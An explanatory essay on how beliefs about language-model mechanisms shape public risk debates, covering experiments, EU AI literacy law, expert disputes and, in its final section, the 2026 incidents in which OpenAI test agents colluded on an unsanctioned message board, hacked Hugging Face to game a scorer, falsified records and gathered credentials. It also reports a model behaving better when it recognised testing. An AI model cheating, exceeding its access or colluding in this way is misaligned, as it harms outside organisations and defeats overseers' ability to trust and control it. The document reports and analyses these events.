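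The researchers took excerpts from published articles about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy, and edited them into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants, all US residents, read seven or eight pages and had to pass a comprehension test. Before and after reading, they answered questions on topics such as who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. The whole experiment included 815 people after exclusions.

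Hou and colleagues compared the two versions using Bayes factors:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{wording has no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{wording has an effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of no effect means the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does. A Bayes factor can therefore give evidence that there is no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one.

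When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both kinds of system, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers, and was inconclusive on the remaining five, including fear of losing control of AI. People who read the anthropomorphic version about language models were no more likely than the others to start using anthropomorphic language themselves.

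A separate group of 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. This suggests that a single reading session can change opinions and that the experiment was long enough to detect a change. The result on society is more convincing because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions on safety testing differed before and after, which could account for some of the change.

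An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to Hou and colleagues, Inie and colleagues found in 2024 that describing AI systems in human terms didn't affect people's trust in them overall, although the effect may depend on the technology and the wording.

These results are compatible with the effect of Chen and colleagues' companion video, because that video differed in its claims as well as its wording. It included the claim that an LLM develops the ability to show empathy and compassion. Replacing "thinks" with "computes" probably has much less effect than removing a claim like that. Wording could still matter to people who read such descriptions every day for years, or its effect could be too small for this experiment to detect.

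### What should a short explanation contain?

The explanation that a chatbot "predicts the next word" is true but can mislead people about what chatbots can do. It also doesn't help them decide when to trust an answer, because it applies to unreliable models as well as reliable ones.

The machine video went further by explaining that chance plays a part in each reply. Its script did not cover reinforcement learning, the searches and saved notes that a product may add, or the lack of any built-in check for truth. Even so, the video seems to have made people less willing to accept contradictions. This may be because people who picture a reply being written word by word no longer assume that anyone has checked whether the end agrees with the beginning.

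A short explanation should tell people what to expect from a chatbot. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, people who had found the rule used to rank the posts made almost perfect predictions without knowing how the computer applied it. The explanation in this table therefore includes only sentences that should change what a user expects.

| Sentence | What it should lead people to expect |
|---|---|
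| A chatbot writes its reply piece by piece, and chance plays a part in each choice. | The same question can get different answers. |
| Nothing in this process checks whether the reply is true. | A fluent answer may be false, and a reference may not exist. |
| Training produced the chatbot's abilities, and nobody can fully explain how they work. | It may solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one. |
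| The company may have added searches, saved notes or tools. | It may find today's news, bring up something from months ago or send an email. |
| This model often makes mistakes with certain kinds of question (with examples). | Those answers need checking first. |

A school or employer has to update the last sentence for every new model. It may also be the most useful sentence, since teaching people about a model's common mistakes has helped them predict its failures in some subjects.

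This combination is untested. Researchers could compare it with the explanation "it predicts the next word." They could check whether people notice an invented reference or know whether a chatbot will remember their allergy next month, since asking people whether they feel better informed would not be enough.

### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It at first required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the main responsibility to itself and the member states. Aholainen (2026) reports in *EU AI Act* that the European Parliament and data protection authorities objected, arguing that organisations should keep a direct duty.

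The EU kept a legal duty on AI literacy but weakened it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. These could include role-specific training, internal guidance and regular awareness sessions. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* adds that the law no longer requires each individual to reach a sufficient level. A company should document its training but doesn't have to certify what each employee knows.

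The duty doesn't specifically require anyone to know how a model works. The Act as adopted in 2024 defined AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. An employer could decide that this includes knowing about tokens and model training, or could teach staff only which customer data they may paste into a chatbot and who must check the reply.

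People who oversee high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, need to know more. Organisations that use these systems must make sure their overseers have the necessary competence, although most of the rules for such systems now apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that Article 4 covers staff and others who operate AI systems on an organisation's behalf. It does not cover the organisation's customers. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system, but this notice doesn't explain how the system works or when it is likely to be wrong.

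Chen and colleagues' results suggest that staff who watch the machine video might become more confident without getting any better at telling true answers from false ones. An employer could point to a record of who had watched it, but that record wouldn't show whether they can spot wrong answers. The employer could test this by giving staff a few chatbot replies from their own work, some of them wrong, and seeing which ones they accept.

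## Does one's view of the mechanism decide which risks get attention?

How people think AI works may also affect which of its dangers they take seriously. Some argue that a language model only predicts words, so warnings that AI could escape human control are science fiction and distract from biased decisions, fake images and other present harms. Others argue that nobody understands what happens inside these models, so nobody can be sure of controlling more powerful ones. Both arguments need a further premise to connect the mechanism to the danger, and people often leave it out.

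### The pause letter and its critics

The two views clashed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter warning of "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The letter's demands, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), were that all AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that governments step in if the labs didn't agree quickly.

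Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the stochastic parrots paper replied to the letter within days, in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but objected that it left out worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

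Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues' main argument against talk of digital minds is about responsibility. Companies build and deploy AI systems, and people who talk this way may end up blaming the software instead of its makers. Like most of their paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", this argument depends very little on how a language model works.

The Wire Science argues explicitly from the mechanism, saying there is no obvious path from models that predict the next word, sound or pixel to an AI that could form a hostile intent or evade every attempt to contain it. But prediction describes only a model's initial training, and leaves out what the model has learned and what it can do with tools.

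Critics of the letter also questioned its supporters' motives. The Wire Science suggests that AI companies find it cheaper to warn about a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm they already cause. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, said the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. It also reports that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. These are good reasons to check the supporters' claims, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

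### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also give priority to less dramatic risks, but for different reasons. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They think people can control AI with methods engineers already use elsewhere, such as monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, and giving each system access only to what it needs.

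Narayanan and Kapoor use "catastrophic misalignment" to mean a disaster that an advanced AI system causes by acting against the intent of its developer or user. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that it might be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, no measurement could settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years.

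Narayanan and Kapoor consider other risks far more important if AI is a normal technology, including entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance. These arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argues that harms like these could accumulate until they threaten humanity's existence, without any AI system taking over. They think such harms are extremely serious but unlikely to go that far.

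One of their examples shows why a simple mechanism isn't necessarily safe. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. Suppose that the robot plans its trip by minimising the travel time

$$t = \frac{d}{v}$$

where $d$ is the distance and $v$ is the speed. If the store is 5 km away, driving at 50 km/h takes six minutes and driving at 150 km/h takes two. The formula contains no speed limits or pedestrians, so the robot drives as fast as it can. Anyone can understand the whole mechanism, and the robot has no hostile intent, but it could still kill someone.

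The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that if a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a real case, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling the same targets forever to collect points instead of finishing the race.

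They answer that people would notice a robot that broke traffic laws. It would fail an early test, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more important work. Their argument therefore depends on testing working better than people who fear a takeover think it does, and not on the mechanism being simple.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, says that its argument is not specific to language models. It predicts gradual effects even if AI's abilities keep growing rapidly. It also says that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The guide therefore doesn't support the view that AI is harmless because it is autocomplete.

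Still, the mechanism affects how far anyone can trust a test. Doctors use general anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do. Unlike a drug, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when Anthropic was testing it and behaved better as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a system's internals. They acknowledge that how much this helps depends partly on investment in interpretability. Their confidence in testing is therefore harder to justify while researchers can explain so little of what they find inside models. The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked real organisations, also count against it.

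The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the category of speculative risk and argues against giving risks lower priority on that basis. Astronomers' response to the asteroid supports this objection, because they took more measurements when the chance of impact was 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI, so the two sides disagree less here than the term "speculative risk" suggests. But nobody has a theory for predicting what a future AI system will do that is as good as the one astronomers used to calculate the asteroid's orbit.

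### A dispute about restricting AI in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson took up the argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that Thompson agrees with them about AI's slow effect on jobs but not about safety. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't know about, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

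Thompson also starts from what developers don't know, but concludes that people could use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, a nearer danger than a takeover. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that this danger is real, but argue that society can still defend itself, for example by checking the software of hospitals, schools and power grids for weaknesses or by screening orders for synthetic biology materials. They don't claim that developers understand their models better than Thompson thinks.

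Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from cybersecurity. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have far outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers can use them, but defenders use them too and often have better access to the software they are checking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was a painful time, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and they don't expect the change to AI to go smoothly by default either.

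Kapoor and Narayanan also think that restrictions on releasing AI models would gain little time, because rivals can match the best models within months. If so, a government relying on restrictions would have to keep tightening them, while better defences would make a hospital safer whoever built the model. But restrictions and defences can work together, and they accept that a short delay could help defenders prepare.

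### Grown rather than designed

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the opacity of AI systems. They argue that because developers grow these systems rather than design them, nobody chooses the aims a system ends up with. Several different aims could produce the behaviour that developers look for in training, so a system with the wrong aim might show it only in new circumstances, perhaps once it is too powerful to stop.

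Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies and warns about this danger. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt development. MIRI's research leaders would put the chance above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near future.

Opacity alone can't support such a figure. A network that recognises cats is also opaque, but people don't worry that it will take over. The argument also depends on future systems being far more capable than people, pursuing goals persistently and acquiring enough power to resist control. MIRI argues for these claims too, so the criticism applies mainly to people who treat "nobody understands it" as the whole argument.

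Opacity removes a safeguard. If developers could read a model's aims from its weights, they could catch a bad aim before release. Since they mostly can't, they have to infer its aims from its behaviour. This is a good reason for caution with powerful systems, but it doesn't show how likely a model is to have a bad aim.

People can also lose control of something they designed. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout seriously harmed many people. They had a detailed theory of the bomb but wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Similarly, someone who could explain most of an AI system might still miss the part that makes it dangerous.

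### The combinations people overlook

A system can be simple or opaque, and its harm can come now or later, but the usual debate covers only two of these four combinations.

| System and timing | Who is concerned about it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, harmful now | Narayanan and Kapoor | Old statistical formulas that help decide how to treat criminal suspects |
| Opaque, dangerous later | Yudkowsky and Soares | A powerful system with an aim that nobody chose |
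| Simple, dangerous later | Russell and Kasirzadeh, whose arguments don't require opacity | A system with the wrong target, or many small harms that add up |
| Opaque, harmful now | DAIR | A company that won't disclose how it trained a product |

Russell's argument applies even to the one-line formula for the paperclip trip, and the harms that concern Kasirzadeh could accumulate through systems that their makers fully understand, though neither writer claims that today's models are simple. A person who thinks chatbots are glorified autocomplete can therefore still worry about what happens when governments and companies rely on millions of them.

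DAIR's statement shows that people worried about present harms also care about opacity. In it, DAIR demands that companies disclose their training data and model architectures. Disclosure would reduce secrecy but would not make the weights easier to explain.

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A bank could decide on loans with a formula that fits on one page, but an applicant it refuses can't challenge even a simple formula without seeing it. They may not need to see the whole formula, since the most useful facts would be which information counted against them and whether it was correct.

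Disclosure helps less with a chatbot that gives false medical advice. Even if the company published everything, a patient still wouldn't know whether to believe a particular answer. Independent tests of how often the chatbot gets medical questions wrong would be more useful, and testers can run them without explaining the weights.

Such tests have to resemble real use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a US medical software company, that was meant to warn hospitals when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had spotted the sepsis first. Narayanan and Kapoor say this kind of error is hard to catch because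 such models are complex. That may be part of the reason, but a doctor who read the list of inputs might have noticed the antibiotics without understanding the rest of the model.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

The claim that distant dangers distract people from present ones is partly psychological, so researchers can test it. Its prominent supporters have included *Nature*, which urged people in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

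Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

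Participants then rated several possible outcomes. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for testing 69 hypotheses. Without the correction, three or four results would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

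| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, that concern fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop would have been some evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, but it didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants.

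In the third experiment, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This fits the argument of Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) that messages about extinction haven't led to lasting public action, and that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of the team work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

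*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes too far, because participants could give every risk a high rating. Newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time, and Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are little evidence of how editors and politicians divide them. Hoes was more careful in comments to the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

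Some policies conflict even if the worries behind them are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that limiting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a dangerous system, but it would also concentrate power. Making models freely available would spread power and help defenders, but nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor say that other policies, such as transparency, help with both kinds of risk.

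### Do people who know more worry about different things?

In autumn 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents answered 16 questions about what AI can already do. The firm counted 12 or more correct answers as a high score (24% of respondents) and seven or fewer as a low one (15%). Respondents also read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far outperform the best humans at almost every mental task, and judged possible reasons for and against developing it.

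| Percentage who called it a good reason | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not to develop superhuman AI** | | | |
| Possible human extinction | 79 | 65 | 48 |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 77 | 66 | 52 |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 75 | 65 | 48 |
| **To develop superhuman AI** | | | |
| Creating abundance | 71 | 67 | 54 |
| Solving major scientific challenges | 69 | 67 | 59 |
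| Ending disease, ageing and death | 55 | 60 | 55 |

The 31-point gap on extinction is much too large to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that understanding AI makes people fear it. The score measured knowledge of what AI can do, not how it works. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who knows this has an obvious reason to worry about losing control, even if they think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

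The high scorers were also older on average, and more than half had been to college, compared with about a fifth of the low scorers. Low scorers were less likely to accept most of the benefits as well as the risks, so some of them may have had weaker opinions about AI. Weaker opinions can't explain the whole difference, though, because the gaps were generally larger for the risks.

Another reason for caution is that the sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, wants strict limits on advanced AI, and the description that respondents read mentioned that critics warn of "extreme risks". *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists extinction among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. But 66% of all respondents chose extinction, and almost as many, 65%, chose the concentration of power. The article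 also cites a YouGov poll in which 74% of Americans were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, and only 37% were concerned that it could end the human race.

People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way: 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI and 39% of low scorers. These answers also call for caution, because even more of the AI workers supported heavily regulated development, so some of them must have supported both policies.

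The survey couldn't show that knowledgeable people neglect present harms, even if its score measured understanding perfectly. Its risk questions covered only future systems, and high scorers were more concerned than low scorers about every risk, including mass unemployment and the concentration of wealth.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Nearly all knew the basic methods, but they disagreed sharply about how dangerous AI is. 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

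Field found that the answers tended to fall into two groups. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that we can always turn it off and that others exaggerate the risks. People who expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself were more worried. Knowing how today's models work doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about what future systems will do and whether anyone can stop them.

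Experts who knew more of the ideas that AI safety researchers use were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the risks. For one such idea, that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves, the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that sceptics may not know the arguments, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read those arguments. About 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Reading a short article about the dangers of AI did little to change participants' beliefs.

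A better test would change what people believe about the mechanism and then make them choose between risks. Researchers could show Chen and colleagues' machine video to a random half of participants, then ask everyone to divide 100 points representing public money among problems such as biased decisions, cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI.

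## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about control?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. This was a limited case of the loss of control that people had been arguing about, and people with very different views of how language models work had to explain it.

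### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test hacking skill. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

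Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model with its own task, and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were runs of an unreleased research model, and the rest were mostly or entirely runs of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

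In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. But Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of the first messages, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The agents had also read a paper about ExploitGym, and wrote that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI hadn't included any such check, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a main cause, but in both accounts the agents were trying to cheat.

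Many agents acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. One, quoted by Axios, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

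Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal system. Staff repaired it and restarted the tests, but the people leading the repair didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

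After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The investigation gives a good idea of how large the attack was, but a less certain one of why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. They warn that its summaries may have made the agents look better-intentioned or more impressive than they were. Agents had falsified entries in about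 7% of the records, although the falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

### Anthropic and the UK's testers

Anthropic soon made a similar disclosure. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that its models had accessed the real systems of three organisations during internal tests, and that nobody had noticed for months. According to Anadolu Agency, these were cybersecurity tests, dating back to April, that Anthropic had misconfigured.

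The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite its report when they mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI considers the institute's incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

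The other cases make it harder to blame the attack on one unusual model. But these agents were all taking hacking tests, which made them more likely to hack the wrong target, so the incidents are weaker evidence of what an agent would do on a task like booking travel.

### Four explanations of the same attack

People offered the public at least four explanations, and each suggests a different remedy.

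| Explanation | What it implies about the mechanism | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured test | Very little, except that the model is good at finding ways out | The company that ran the test | Better isolation, monitoring and outside audits |
| Reward for the wrong thing | Training strengthened habits that raised scores, including cheating | Whoever chose the tasks and rewards | Reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible |
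| Misalignment | Training produced a drive to succeed that carries over to new situations | The developer, and perhaps an industry moving too fast | Research on alignment, proof of safety, slower development |
| "Rogue AI" | The system has aims of its own and resists control | Unclear, and easily the machine | A kill switch or a ban |

The case that a misconfigured test caused the episode is strong. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told an interviewer that OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented it, according to the AI Now Institute, where she works. OpenAI admits that it monitored much of its training and internal coding but not these tests.

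Klonick, a law professor, concludes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open." This is a little too simple, since the agents also used previously unknown flaws. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the models had become more capable. If he is right, OpenAI should have noticed that a set-up good enough for earlier models was no longer good enough.

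A better-built test would have contained the agents, but it wouldn't explain why they tried to get out, which OpenAI attributes to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and the training rewarded some of this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks the messages began because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks.

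Eryk Salvaggio gives a similar explanation in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, but he uses it to argue that there is no mind behind the attack. He calls the agents a "stochastic flock", or many stochastic parrots. He describes the 1,200 agents as one model run 1,200 times, which can mean the same mistake is made 1,200 times. (There were two models, but one did nearly all of the work.) In his view, talk of rogue AI hides people's decisions to remove the safeguards, set impossible tasks and leave the agents unwatched.

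Salvaggio is right about those decisions, and his point about copies helps explain why so many agents joined in. The word "parrot" adds much less, since he accepts that agents succeed at tasks and that their behaviour is worth worrying about. Telling people that a system has no mind shouldn't reassure them if it can still break into a company.

Scott Alexander, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, takes the third view in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He lists mitigating factors, including the missing safeguards and that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. He also accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told. "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" he writes. He answers the objection that language models only predict the next token by arguing that training on tasks gives them goals based on success.

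His explanation starts from the same training as Salvaggio's, but they disagree about whether it is useful to call the result a goal. This matters if the word helps predict what the agents will do elsewhere, and there is a little evidence that it does. OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a software package, which isn't a hacking test, broke into the original, copied it and handed in the copy. But one example from a company's own search can't show how common this behavior is.

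"Rogue AI" is the least precise of the four. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the phrase amounts to saying "it's not us to blame, it's the model." Alexander mentions Samuel Hammond's narrower definition, under which a rogue AI has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly meet that definition. The agents were still running on OpenAI's computers, and when they discussed falsifying records in their chains of thought, they meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But the outside investigation stopped at 13 July, and agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

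Some existential-risk organisations drew stronger conclusions. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did things that "would be a serious felony if a human had done them". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, renewed his call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. The attack is much better evidence for the first claim than for a ban, because the case for a ban also depends on what more powerful systems would do.

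### An unexpected agreement about OpenAI

Timnit Gebru and the Future of Life Institute, who took opposite sides over the 2023 pause letter, made much the same complaint about how OpenAI had presented the attack. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs (2026) quotes Gebru calling OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She objected that journalists were writing about rogue models instead of "what OpenAI just did".

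Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilt into the neighbourhood. He said people would demand transparency, accountability and stronger safeguards rather than marvel at the chemical.

Some people went further and called the attack a publicity stunt. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton argues that it would be a strange way to advertise because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with law enforcement involved. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

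### Was it a present problem or a speculative risk?

The attack caused harm and was also evidence about a danger that many people had called speculative. It shows that agents can harm outsiders while acting against their developer's intent, but not that they would try to take over anything larger, since nearly everything they did went toward raising a test score or helping other agents cheat.

One detail does fit the warnings that AI systems would seek power whatever their aims. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. OpenAI had trained the agents to work in teams, which could also explain this, and the investigators' scope was too narrow for them to determine the cause.

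OpenAI's later tests give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in monitoring and limited access. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack its systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI achieved both results without needing to explain the learned mechanism. But these are OpenAI's claims about its own safeguards, and the monitoring may have benefited from hindsight.

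A hundredfold reduction also means less when there are so many agents. If each of $n$ agents independently has a probability $p$ of starting an attack, the chance that at least one does so is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a company runs 20,000 agents in a test and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, at least one attack is practically certain. If the chance for each agent falls to 1 in 100,000, the chance of an attack is about 18% per test, but about 86% over ten tests. These figures assume that agents act independently, which real agents don't, because they are copies of the same model and can pass on what they find.

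The events are therefore awkward for both sides. Ordinary precautions might well have prevented this attack, which weakens the claim that only a full understanding of the model could have done so. Yet a leading AI company with plenty of money and expertise didn't take them, despite two months of warning signs. This weakens the case for relying on such precautions, since they work only if companies use them.

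### What did people need to understand in order to respond?

Hugging Face had to notice the intruder, cancel its credentials and report it to law enforcement, and it did so before anyone had told it which model was responsible or how that model worked. It did need to know something about AI products, though. According to Platformer, it used Chinese models to analyse the attack because the leading American ones restrict help with hacking.

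In *The OpenAI Hack & the Question of Intent*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz sets out three research explanations of the agents' behaviour. He argues that all three fit the facts and that none changes what a company should do the next day.

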